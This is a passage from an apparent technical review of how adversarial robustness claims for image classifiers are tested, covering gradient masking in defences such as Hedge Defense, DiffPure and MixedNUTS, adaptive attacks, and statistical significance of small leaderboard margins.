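2. Take two gradient steps that lower the loss for $\hat{y}$, which gives a new image $x'$.
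3. Return the model's scores for $x'$.

The layer makes the model more confident in the class it already predicts for $x$, whether that prediction is right or an attack has made it wrong. The predicted class stays the same, apart from rare numerical errors. The processed model therefore has the same adversarial examples as its base, and the true robustness gain is zero.

The scores change to show high confidence almost everywhere, so the loss becomes nearly flat and gradient attacks fail. Square Attack is also less effective, because it needs the scores to show whether a random change helped. An attack that uses only the predicted class is unaffected. When Croce and colleagues ran one such attack, RayS, with 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% for both the base model and the processed one.

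The designers had also run label-only attacks, which left both models at 86.0%, close to their 88.0% on unmodified images. An attack that barely affects the base model cannot show whether the defence works. The designers also acknowledged that examples transferred from the base model get around the layer. Transferred examples made with APGD on the usual loss left both models at 63.7%.

Even 63.7% is probably too high. RobustBench gives an upper bound of 60.04% for what appears to be the same base network, and this bound also applies to the processed model because the layer doesn't change decisions. The claimed 79.2% is about five points above the current CIFAR-10 record.

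### Hedge Defense

Hedge Defense does change decisions, so testing it takes more work. Before classifying an image, it moves the image within 8/255 so as to raise the total loss over all ten classes:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \; \sum_{k=1}^{10} L(f(x+\delta), k)$$

It does this with 20 PGD steps from a random starting point. The idea is that the loss changes faster around an attacked image than around an ordinary one, so these steps should easily undo a false prediction and leave a correct one unchanged.

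The designers mostly tested it with adversarial examples computed on the base model, and found gains of 2 to 4 points. Their adaptive attack was equivalent to BPDA but ignored the random start. Croce and colleagues combined BPDA with an average over four random starts. To save time, they shortened the defence to five steps while computing the attack, then tested the images on the full 20-step version. The results for three base models, in percent, were:

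| Base model | Base alone | Hedge, transfer from base | Hedge, both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (2020) | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2019) | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| ResNet-18 (2020) | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 |

Testing Hedge Defense only with attacks transferred from the base model would have suggested gains of 3 to 9 points, because the defence moves many attacked images back to the right class if the attacker hasn't allowed for it. The gains disappear once the attack includes the defence's own movement. With SODEF, by contrast, the transfer attack was the stronger one. The random start causes variation of up to about 0.3 points, so the results for the second and third models are no different from the base.

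Hedge Defense may also push a correctly classified image near the decision boundary into another class. Failed attacks often leave images near the boundary, but AutoAttack's default output discards those images and restores the originals. This is one reason that transferring the default output made Hedge Defense look better than it was.

### Purification with diffusion models

Defences that clean images before classification have since become much more elaborate. Some use a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They add enough random noise to an image to drown out a small adversarial change, then use the model to remove the noise in many small steps. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, can be placed in front of any classifier without retraining it.

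Much of the dispute over DiffPure concerns whether attacks on it computed the right gradient. The gradient must pass back through dozens of denoising steps, each a run of a large network, and storing the intermediate values from every step usually takes more memory than is available. The DiffPure paper therefore uses the adjoint method, which stores very little and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time.

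*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, a 2025 paper, explains that this gradient is exact in theory but in practice depends on the numerical solver. If the forward process shrinks the difference between two images a thousandfold, running it backwards magnifies rounding errors a thousandfold. SODEF has the same difficulty because its designers also used the adjoint method and built its block to shrink differences.

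These errors inflate the defence's measured accuracy. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared BPDA, which treats purification as the identity on the backward pass, with an attack that computes gradients through the purification. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 46.84% under the second attack. The accuracy of GDMP, a related defence, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. The identity is a poor approximation because the diffusion model replaces much of the image's fine detail.

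Lee and Kim used a simplified surrogate for the denoising process when computing gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) avoids this approximation with gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient of the whole pipeline. DiffPure and GDMP again did worse than their designers had claimed.

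An exact gradient isn't enough either. *ADBM* (2024) criticises an earlier attack that used checkpointing for taking too few steps and too few random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which controlling the defence's randomness reduced robust accuracy to 16.8%. That attacker knows more than a real one would, so 16.8% isn't comparable with the figures above. The drop still suggests that much of the measured robustness came from the noise and little from the cleaning.

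AutoAttack is a poor test for these defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory cost and randomness. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack less successful than plain PGD with averaging. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models isn't a reliable fix, since it has sometimes been weaker than the standard version.

### Purification by compression

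Lossy image compression also discards fine detail, and it is much faster than diffusion. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compressed and reconstructed ImageNet photographs before passing them to ordinary classifiers. Some of its compression models are trained only to reproduce the original closely. Others are trained for realism and fill in plausible texture where compression removed the original texture.

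One of the plainer models, Hyperprior, showed extreme gradient masking. Under PGD with true gradients at 4/255, it kept 78.84% accuracy, about the same as with no attack. Replacing part of its gradient with random numbers made no difference, so the gradient had been no more useful to the attack than noise. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compression and used it as the substitute in BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

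The high-realism models held up better. With a ResNet-50 classifier, CRDR kept 34.50% accuracy at 4/255 under the strongest of several adaptive attacks, compared with 16.30% in its low-realism setting. A similar model, MRIC, kept 39.00% with high realism and 26.68% with low realism. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides real robustness rather than gradient masking.

But these attacks used only ten steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, they gave PGD more steps against CRDR, which left these accuracies in percent:

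| PGD steps | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 | Low realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10 | 16.24 | 24.36 | 8.56 |
| 50 | 23.30 | 9.38 | 10.86 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 20.84 | 8.24 | 8.86 | 2.42 |
| 200 | 19.94 | 7.70 | 7.46 | 1.70 |
| 400 | 19.22 | 7.68 | 6.46 | 1.52 |

High realism keeps its advantage in every row, which supports the claim that it makes attacks harder. But its absolute accuracy falls from the ten-step figure by nearly half at 4/255 and by almost three quarters at 8/255. At 36%, CRDR would be slightly ahead of an older adversarially trained network that kept 33.20% under ten steps of PGD, but at 19% it is far behind.

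Some evidence also suggests that masking remains. At 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced the accuracy of high-realism CRDR to 21.18% using gradients from another realism setting, but only to 23.92% using its true gradients. The other setting's gradients shouldn't help if the true ones were fully informative. That attack also ran for ten steps, so a longer version would probably lower the 400-step figures further.

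The most relevant result for post-processing is that putting CRDR in front of eleven leading robust models from RobustBench lowered the accuracy of every one. Compression can give an ordinary classifier some robustness, but these models already had more than it could provide, and it removed detail they needed.

### Does it help to make attacks expensive?

Defenders can reply that real attackers have limited time and computing power, so a defence that multiplies the computation an attack needs might be useful even if it leaves true robust accuracy unchanged. Croce and colleagues suggest that a defence's extra computation could become a strength if it imposes even more computation on the attacker.

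Their own case studies mostly suggest the opposite. The anti-adversary layer makes classification eight times slower, but a transfer attack takes no more computation than an attack on the base model. By a rough count, attacking Hedge Defense takes 24 gradient computations per step, six for each of the four random starts, compared with one for the base model. The defender does 46 times as much computation for every image, whether or not it is attacked.

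K-winners-take-all is a better case for the defenders because it adds almost no computation to classification, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 gradients per step. But nobody showed that this many were necessary, and an attack that uses less computation may exist. The computation used by the best known attack is only an upper bound on what the best possible attack would need, just as measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

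A claim that processing increases the computation an attack needs would therefore need a curve of accuracy against the attacker's computation, for both the base and the processed model. The curve should use the attacks that need the least computation, including transfer from the base model and attacks on shortened versions of the defence. The table for CRDR is a small example of such a curve, and most of the drop comes within the first 50 steps, which take little computation. The comparison should also include the defender's extra computation, because it could have been used for a larger base model. Räber and colleagues estimate that compression makes classification four times slower, and that one diffusion defence makes it more than 7,200 times slower.

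Randomised defences are also easier to beat if the attacker can try again. If a defence classifies an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it is right on all of ten attempts is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. One randomised classifier that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified even unmodified images in 5 to 10% of runs, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting the original image. An accuracy figure based on one run per image would therefore have to include a limit on the number of attempts and a reason to think that the system can enforce it.

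## Which post-processing methods have kept what they claimed?

Mixtures of models and changes to the weights have held up better than added layers and test-time defences, partly because their claims are more modest. MixedNUTS and its predecessor, adaptive smoothing, give up a little of the base model's robust accuracy in exchange for higher accuracy on unmodified images. The gain is easy to confirm because measuring it requires no attack. The loss is harder to verify, because an attack that misses adversarial examples on the mixture makes the loss look smaller than it is.

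### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

Both methods combine an ordinary, highly accurate network with an adversarially trained one. Let $a_i(x)$ and $r_i(x)$ be the probabilities that the accurate and the robust model give to class $i$. The mixture's score for that class is

$$m_i(x) = \log\bigl((1-w)\,a_i(x) + w\,r_i(x)\bigr)$$

where $w$ is the weight of the robust model. The logarithm turns the mixed probabilities back into scores. Without it, an attack would convert probabilities into probabilities a second time, which can mask the gradient.

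AutoAttack reduces the accurate model's accuracy to 0%. The mixture can still keep most of the robust model's robustness because the accurate model can't give a wrong class a probability above 1, so it adds at most $1-w$ to that class's probability in the mixture, where $w$ is the robust model's weight. If the robust model's probability for the right class is at least $(1-w)/w$ higher than for any other class, the right class still wins. At $w = 0.8$, a lead of 0.25 is enough. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any $w$ of at least one half.

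The mixture therefore needs a robust model that has high confidence when it classifies attacked images correctly, so that it can outweigh the accurate model. The robust model should also have low confidence when it misclassifies unmodified images, so that the accurate model can correct it. Bai and colleagues measured the confidence margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, for a pair of small CIFAR-10 networks. The robust network's margin averaged 0.774 on attacked images it classified correctly and 0.434 on unmodified images it got wrong. The ordinary network's margin was 0.982 on unmodified images it got right and 0.986 on attacked images it got wrong, so its confidence does not indicate whether it is right.

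### Adaptive smoothing

Adaptive smoothing chooses a different $w$ for each image. A small "mixing network" takes internal features of both models as input and is meant to output a high weight for attacked images and a lower one for the rest. It is in effect an attack detector, and such detectors have a poor record. Adaptive smoothing builds on a detector design whose detection rate fell to near zero when earlier attacks targeted the classifier and detector together. If an attacker can push $w$ low enough, the accurate model determines the prediction and the robustness is lost. The guarantee above doesn't protect against this unless the designer sets a lower limit on $w$.

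Bai and colleagues tried to prevent it by training the mixing network on adversarial examples. The results on CIFAR-100 depended heavily on which attack they trained with (accuracies in percent):

| Attack used in training | Unmodified | PGD without the mixing network's gradient | PGD with all gradients | AutoAttack | Adapted AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the mixing network's gradient | 83.99 | 40.04 | 30.59 | 23.54 | 23.78 |
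| PGD with all gradients | 83.96 | 39.80 | 34.48 | 26.37 | 26.17 |
| APGD | 80.90 | 39.26 | 38.92 | 32.94 | 32.80 |

The robust half alone had 69.17% accuracy on unmodified images, 40.86% under PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack. If the first mixture had been tested only with the weakest attack, it would have seemed to gain almost 15 points on unmodified images and lose 0.8 points under attack, but it lost 13.4 points under AutoAttack.

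The adapted AutoAttack in the last column includes an APGD run that also tries to lower $w$. This made little difference to accuracy, which even rose slightly for the first mixture. Adding an attack can't alone raise accuracy, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

### How MixedNUTS reshapes confidence

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, went back to a fixed weight and changed the robust model's scores instead. They first shift and scale the scores for each image so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. Each standardised score $z$ then becomes

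$$M(z) = s\,|u|^p\,\mathrm{sgn}(u), \qquad u = \mathrm{GELU}(z + c)$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings clearly negative values close to zero. With the CIFAR-100 settings of $s = 0.612$, $c = -2.14$ and $p = 3.57$, a score of 5 becomes 25.9, 3.4 becomes 0.94, 3.3 becomes 0.65, and anything below 2 becomes practically zero.

Suppose one class has a score of 5 and the other 99 are below 2. After the transformation, the robust model gives the first class almost all the probability, and the accurate model can't change the outcome. If the top two classes instead have scores of 3.4 and 3.3, the transformation shrinks the margin between them to about 0.006. The robust model has a weight of 0.986, so the accurate model can change the outcome when the margin is below about 0.014. If the accurate model ranks the runner-up higher, the mixture will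 too.

MixedNUTS also converts the accurate model's output to 1 for its predicted class and 0 for every other class. This removes that model's misleading confidence, but also its gradient.

The designers chose $s$, $p$ and $c$ by trying 512 combinations on 1,000 of the test images. They wanted to let the accurate model correct as many mistakes as possible while keeping a sufficient margin on 98.5% of the attacked images that the robust model gets right. Tuning on test images could have inflated the result, but there is no sign of it on CIFAR. The mixture's robust accuracy was lower on those 1,000 images than on the other 9,000, at 41.60% versus 41.82% on CIFAR-100 and 69.20% versus 69.77% on CIFAR-10.

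### What the mixtures gain and lose

On CIFAR-100, both methods use the leading single model as their robust half, the WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing uses that paper's WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-10, while MixedNUTS uses the RaWideResNet-70-16 from *Robust Principles* (2023). Each pair of figures gives the robust model's accuracy alone and then the mixture's, in percent:

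| Dataset | Mixture | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 75.22 → 83.08 | 42.66 → 41.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 75.22 → 85.21 | 42.66 → 38.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 93.27 → 95.19 | 71.07 → 69.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 93.25 → 95.23 | 70.69 → 68.06 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 78.92 → 81.48 | 59.56 → 58.50 |

The CIFAR-10 version of MixedNUTS loses 1.36 points of robust accuracy compared with the RaWideResNet it contains. Readers can easily compare it with a WideResNet-70-16 by mistake, because RobustBench lists the architecture as ResNet-152 plus WideResNet-70-16 and the table of base models in *MixedNUTS* has its column headings swapped. That comparison would give a loss of 0.98 points.

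One of the MeanSparse models is also built on this RaWideResNet. MeanSparse claimed a gain in robustness over the base model and MixedNUTS claimed a loss, but the MixedNUTS model now has higher accuracy than the MeanSparse one, both on unmodified images and under attack.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often images are attacked. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of accuracy on unmodified images and loses 0.86 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall as long as less than about 90% of the images are attacked. On CIFAR-10, the break-even point is about 59%. Someone who expects every image to be attacked would do better with the robust model alone.

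The extra accuracy also requires a second large network, pre-trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. Running both networks takes 25% more computation than running the robust model alone on CIFAR-10 and 39% more on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training can also trade robustness for accuracy by giving less weight to attacked images. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Bai and colleagues found that MixedNUTS offered a better trade-off between the two than TRADES networks trained with several such weights. They also trained a larger TRADES network to match the size of the mixture, and it did no better than the original. They suspect that the training schedule didn't suit the larger network, so this comparison doesn't show whether size explains MixedNUTS's advantage.

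### The attack behind the MixedNUTS figures

MixedNUTS puts two obstacles in the way of a gradient attack. The accurate model's output of ones and zeros has a slope of zero, and the transformation of the robust model's scores is nearly flat for low scores. The designers therefore built a substitute model for computing gradients:

$$\tilde m_i(x) = \log\bigl((1-v)\,a_i(x) + 0.9\,v\,r_i(x) + 0.1\,v\,r'_i(x)\bigr)$$

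Here $a_i$ are the accurate model's ordinary probabilities, $r_i$ and $r'_i$ are the robust model's probabilities before and after the transformation, and $v$ is a weight chosen for the substitute. This applies the idea behind BPDA, using one substitute for the whole output stage.

MixedNUTS reports results for two versions of AutoAttack, both of which take gradients from a substitute for the real mixture. The first also computes the loss on the substitute. It left accuracy at 69.71% on CIFAR-10, 41.80% on CIFAR-100 and 58.50% on ImageNet, and RobustBench lists the two CIFAR figures as best known. The second computes the loss from the real mixture's scores and left accuracy at 70.08%, 41.91% and 58.62%. The model submitted to the leaderboard includes this second version, so even the AutoAttack column for MixedNUTS comes from an adapted attack.

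Bai and colleagues also tested the attack without the substitute, making the robust model's whole gradient pass through the transformation. The CIFAR-100 mixture then kept 42.97% robust accuracy, more than the 42.67% that its robust half keeps under AutoAttack. An evaluation without the substitute would therefore have reported a 0.3-point gain in robustness on top of the 7.86-point gain in accuracy. The leaderboard's warning flag wouldn't have caught the mistake, because Square Attack broke only 12 more images. With the substitute, Square Attack broke no images that the gradient attacks had missed.

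These are still the designers' own attacks, and RobustBench lists no stronger attack from anyone else. But these attacks deserve more trust than the original tests of MeanSparse, because they replaced the gradient where the design blocks it. The result was also close to the designers' target. They chose settings to keep about 98.5% of the robust half's accuracy under attack, based on attacks on the robust half without the transformation. The mixture kept 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on CIFAR-100.

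A claim of this kind also holds up despite errors that would undermine a claimed gain in robustness. If a better attack broke another 50 of the 10,000 images on CIFAR-100, the loss in robustness would rise from 0.86 to 1.36 points, but the 7.86-point gain in ordinary accuracy would not change. An error of similar size would have erased half of MeanSparse's claimed gain on the RaWideResNet.

### Changing only the weights

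Two networks with the same architecture usually can't be averaged weight by weight, because training from different random starts gives corresponding weights different roles. It works if both descend from the same trained network. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) against attacks with a limit on the largest change. They then trained a copy for 10 more epochs against attacks with a Euclidean limit and combined the two sets of weights:

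$$\theta(t) = t\,\theta_{\text{original}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{copy}}$$

A network made this way is called a model soup. Setting $t = 1$ gives the original network, but the soup with the highest robust accuracy under the largest-change limit had $t = 0.9$. On ImageNet the best $t$ was above 1, so the best soup moved the original's weights further away from the copy's. In both cases, some exposure to a different threat model apparently improved robustness under the first one.

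Soups worked less well as a replacement for training. Croce and colleagues also mixed three networks, each trained for a different limit, and counted an image as robust only if it survived all three kinds of attack. The soups reached 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three kinds together.

Robust critical fine-tuning changes a single layer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, proceed in three steps:

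1. For each layer, find the change to its weights, up to 10% of their Euclidean length, that raises the loss on adversarial examples the most.
2. Take the layer where this increase is smallest and train it further on unmodified images, with all other layers frozen.
3. Interpolate between the old and new weights, and keep the point with the best ordinary accuracy that preserves robustness.

They report gains of about 1.5 to 2 points on unmodified images and on images with natural disturbances such as fog, with robust accuracy unchanged or slightly better. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by about 0.3 points early in the interpolation.

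Zhu and colleagues also prove that the increase found in the first step limits how much the further training can harm robustness, but the proof doesn't fully cover the method in practice. It assumes that the attacker recomputes the adversarial examples after the weights change, whereas the practical version computes them once, on the original network, to save time. It also applies only to weight changes of up to 10%, and the formula for the second step includes no such limit. The method's claim therefore rests on measured accuracy, as the other methods' claims do.

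Neither method adds an operation to the network, so BPDA would have nothing to replace, and the attack shortfall should stay about the same. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table offers some support for this. It includes four networks from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which use averages of the weights from different points in training. Adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered their AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 points.

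A stable shortfall also makes the choice of attack matter less when comparing soups. Croce and colleagues tested their soups with 40 steps of APGD instead of AutoAttack, so their absolute figures are probably too high, but the error should be similar for every value of $t$.

The main doubts are chance and selection. A gain of 0.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is 30 test images, which may be luck with this test set. Both methods also produce a network for each interpolation point, and someone then picks the best. The soup at $t = 0.9$ scored highest on the same test images used to report its accuracy, so part of its lead over the original could be luck.

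### How far accuracy fell after AutoAttack

The gap between AutoAttack accuracy and best known accuracy is a lower limit on AutoAttack's shortfall. These are the figures from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table and its CIFAR-100 table, in percent:

| Model | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference | Source of the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven ordinary adversarially trained networks | CIFAR-10 | 56.86 to 66.58 | 56.82 to 66.56 | 0.01 to 0.13 | MultiTargeted |
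| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 68.06 | 68.06 | 0.00 | none listed |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-100 | 38.72 | 38.72 | 0.00 | none listed |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 41.91 | 41.80 | 0.11 | adapted AutoAttack |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 70.08 | 69.71 | 0.37 | adapted AutoAttack |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 2.18 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 2.53 | APGD with BPDA |
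| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 3.14 | APGD with BPDA |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 7.08 | APGD transferred from the base |

The differences aren't strictly comparable because their starting points differ. MixedNUTS looks especially good partly because its AutoAttack figure already includes the substitute gradient. Its difference on CIFAR-100 would be 1.17 points instead of 0.11 if measured from the 42.97% that MixedNUTS kept when the gradient had to pass through the transformation.

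The zeros for adaptive smoothing are the least informative entries, because they mean only that the leaderboard lists no stronger attack on those models. MeanSparse's difference was also zero until someone tried BPDA. The adapted AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 0.12 and 0.14 points on the smaller mixtures trained with APGD, which is mildly reassuring. But adaptive smoothing relies on a network that an attacker would want to target, and its designers built both that network and the adapted attack.

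## How large must a margin be before it means anything?

MeanSparse seemed to add 1.57 points on CIFAR-10, or 157 of the 10,000 test images. The test images are a sample of the photographs that could have gone into the dataset, and both models would have scored slightly differently on another sample. A margin that a different sample could easily reverse is poor evidence about which model is more robust.

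### The sampling error of one accuracy

Suppose each test image is a random draw from a large population of similar photographs, and the model withstands the attack on a share $p$ of them. An image scores 1 if the model withstands the attack and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the scores a variance of $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

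$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for an accuracy of 73.71% on 10,000 images is $\sqrt{0.7371 \times 0.2629 / 10{,}000}$, or 0.44 percentage points. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the uncertainty is roughly ±0.9 points. On 1,000 images, the number used in many tests of test-time defences, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

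If the base model and the processed model had been tested on separate samples, their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.62 points. The gain of 1.57 points would then be 2.5 standard errors. The RaWideResNet's gain of 1.01 points would be only 1.6 standard errors, which most people would attribute to chance.

This calculation is wrong here because both models are tested on the same images. If a sample happens to contain many hard images, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes.

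### Discordant images

An image that both models classify correctly under attack, or that both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference. Only the discordant images matter, which exactly one of the two models gets right. RobustBench's tables list totals and not results for single images, so the split below is invented, but its totals are the real ones for the large CIFAR-10 network:

| | Base model right | Base model wrong | Total |
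|---|---|---|---|
| Processed model right | 7,271 | 257 | 7,528 |
| Processed model wrong | 100 | 2,372 | 2,472 |
| Total | 7,371 | 2,629 | 10,000 |

Let $b$ be the number of images that only the processed model gets right (257) and $c$ the number that only the base model gets right (100). Score each image +1, −1 or 0 accordingly. The average score is the measured gain, $(b-c)/n$. The average squared score is $(b+c)/n$, and subtracting the square of the average gives the variance. The standard error of the gain is therefore

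$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 257 and 100 images, the standard error is 0.19 points, less than a third of the figure for separate samples. The gain is more than eight standard errors.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the models were equally good against this attack, each discordant image would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

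$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and by chance alone it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Here it is $157^2/357$, or 69, and the probability of such an uneven split by luck is below one in a trillion.

The answer depends on how many images are discordant, even when the net gain stays at 157:

| Only processed right | Only base right | Standard error (points) | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
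| 157 | 0 | 0.12 | 12.6 |
| 257 | 100 | 0.19 | 8.3 |
| 657 | 500 | 0.34 | 4.6 |
| 1,979 | 1,822 | 0.62 | 2.5 |

The error in the last row is the same as for separate samples, because the row has as many discordant images as we would expect if the two models' failures were unrelated. A base model and its processed copy share nearly all their weights, so their failures should overlap far more than unrelated failures would.

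This gain is significant however much the two models' errors overlap. The models make 2,629 and 2,472 errors, so at most 5,101 images can be discordant, and even then the statistic would be 4.8. The RaWideResNet's gain of 101 images is significant if fewer than about 2,600 images are discordant, which is very likely because the two models are versions of one network.

### The four-image record on ImageNet

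The first version of *MeanSparse* also claimed a record accuracy on ImageNet, 59.64% against 59.56% for the base model. The benchmark uses a fixed test set of 5,000 images, which Croce and colleagues drew at random from ImageNet's validation set. The two accuracies therefore correspond to 2,982 and 2,978 images, a difference of four.

A four-image margin is not significant at the usual 5% level, however the gains and losses split. In the best case for the operator, the processed model gained four images and lost none. The probability that four fair coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. If the processed model gained 14 images and lost 10, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 54%.

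The formula for McNemar's statistic fails at such small counts. For four images against none it gives 4.0, just over the 3.84 limit, which would wrongly make the record significant. With few discordant images the coin-toss probabilities have to be computed exactly. That gives these limits for a two-sided test at 5%, with the last three rows approximate:

| Net gain | Points, if out of 10,000 | Most discordant images at which the gain is significant |
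|---|---|---|
| 5 images or fewer | 0.05 | never significant |
| 6 images | 0.06 | 6 |
| 10 images | 0.10 | 20 |
| 20 images | 0.20 | 90 |
| 50 images | 0.50 | 620 |
| 100 images | 1.00 | 2,550 |

Many places on the leaderboard depend on margins this small. Of the 49 gaps between neighbours in the first 50 entries of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, 13 are five images or fewer, so the order of those neighbours could be due to chance no matter how their failures overlap. Another 23 gaps are below half a percentage point. Most neighbours are separately trained networks, which probably disagree on more images than a base model and its processed copy do.

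The current ImageNet claim of 2.56 points is a different matter. It corresponds to 128 of 5,000 images and is significant with any overlap.

### Why a significant gain can still be false

Sampling error can't explain the 1.57-point gain, yet the gain vanished once an attacker gave the operator a usable gradient. This doesn't contradict McNemar's test, which shows only that the processed model would also do better than its base on other photographs of the same kind, as long as the attack is AutoAttack. The more important question is whether the gain holds under other attacks, and the test doesn't measure that.

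The difference in attack shortfall between the two models is a bias, an error in the same direction on every sample. If AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for an extra 1.57% of images because of the operator, it will miss them for about an extra 1.57% of any new images too. Collecting more images reduces the random error but not the bias.

Suppose the true gain is exactly zero and the whole measured gain comes from the change in shortfall. With the same shares of discordant images as before, tests of different sizes would typically give:

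| Test images | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.88 | −2.1 to +5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | +0.4 to +2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | +1.53 to +1.61 |

Only the smallest test has an interval that includes the true value of zero. The larger the test, the more confident the wrong conclusion.

The same caution applies to the adapted attack, which left the three MeanSparse models 61, 213 and 41 images behind their base models. The deficit of 213 images is larger than sampling error can explain, however much the two models' errors overlap. The deficits of 61 and 41 images are significant only if fewer than about 940 and 420 images, respectively, are discordant. Even a significant deficit wouldn't prove that a processed model is less robust, since both scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy.

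A significance test is therefore worth running first, because it requires no extra attacks and can give enough reason to reject a claim like the four-image record. It can't confirm that a model is more robust.

### Does a deterministic operator need a significance test?

One argument for leaving out significance tests is that an operator like MeanSparse's is deterministic. It has no random weights to train and always produces the same scores for the same image, so a second run would seem to add nothing.

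But repeating a run on the same images can't reveal sampling error. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, runs its language models without random sampling of their output and attributes the remaining uncertainty to the limited number of test items. It measures this uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new test sets from the existing one, allowing repeats, and recomputes the result for each. To compare two models, a paired bootstrap keeps both results for the same item together. On the invented counts above, it would also give an error of about 0.19 points.

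The argument from determinism is correct if the claim concerns only these 10,000 images, because the score is then simply a count. But nobody needs a more robust classifier for images whose labels are already known, and a paper about a method makes a claim about other images, and usually about other models too.

Determinism does remove one source of variation. Hedge Defense, introduced in the 2021 paper *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as a Defense*, uses a random starting point for every image. The paper reports three evaluations for each of nine models, with variation mostly around 0.1 points, and concludes that the improvement is "stable and reliable". The improvement was stable across evaluations, but a better attack later removed it. The three evaluations measured how much the random starts affected the score, not the error caused by using a weaker attack.

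### Attack seeds and restarts

Measured robust accuracy can vary between runs even when the model is deterministic, because APGD and Square Attack both make random choices. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four adversarially trained models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was between 0.000 and 0.018 percentage points, which is fewer than two images in the CIFAR test set.

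*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) gives similar figures for an attack that learns its own update rule. On each of four CIFAR-10 models, accuracy varied by at most 0.02 points across four runs. The learned rule lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 0.15 points more than the ordinary version of the attack did, so even on these ordinary networks, changing the attack had several times the effect of changing the seed.

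The choice of the attack's random seed adds negligible error to a claimed gain of one point, at least on models without gradient masking. Close agreement between seeds doesn't show that the attack is strong, because every run may fail for the same reason.

Extra restarts lower a model's score rather than averaging out as repeated measurements do. A model that gets fewer restarts than the other therefore has an advantage, and the error bars don't reflect this advantage.

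### Training seeds

Training the same network again from different random weights gives a model with a slightly different robust accuracy. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, published figures for the standard deviation between reruns include these:

- 0.18 points for ordinary adversarial training and 0.13 for a modified version, from five runs each under 100 steps of PGD, in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023);
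- 0.06 to 0.07 points for two other training methods, from three runs each and without weight averaging, in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022).

These standard deviations are rough estimates because each comes from only a few runs. If the results are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.18 from five runs is compatible with a true value between 0.11 and 0.52, and one of 0.07 from three runs is compatible with a true value between 0.04 and 0.44. These ranges overlap, so the two papers may not disagree.

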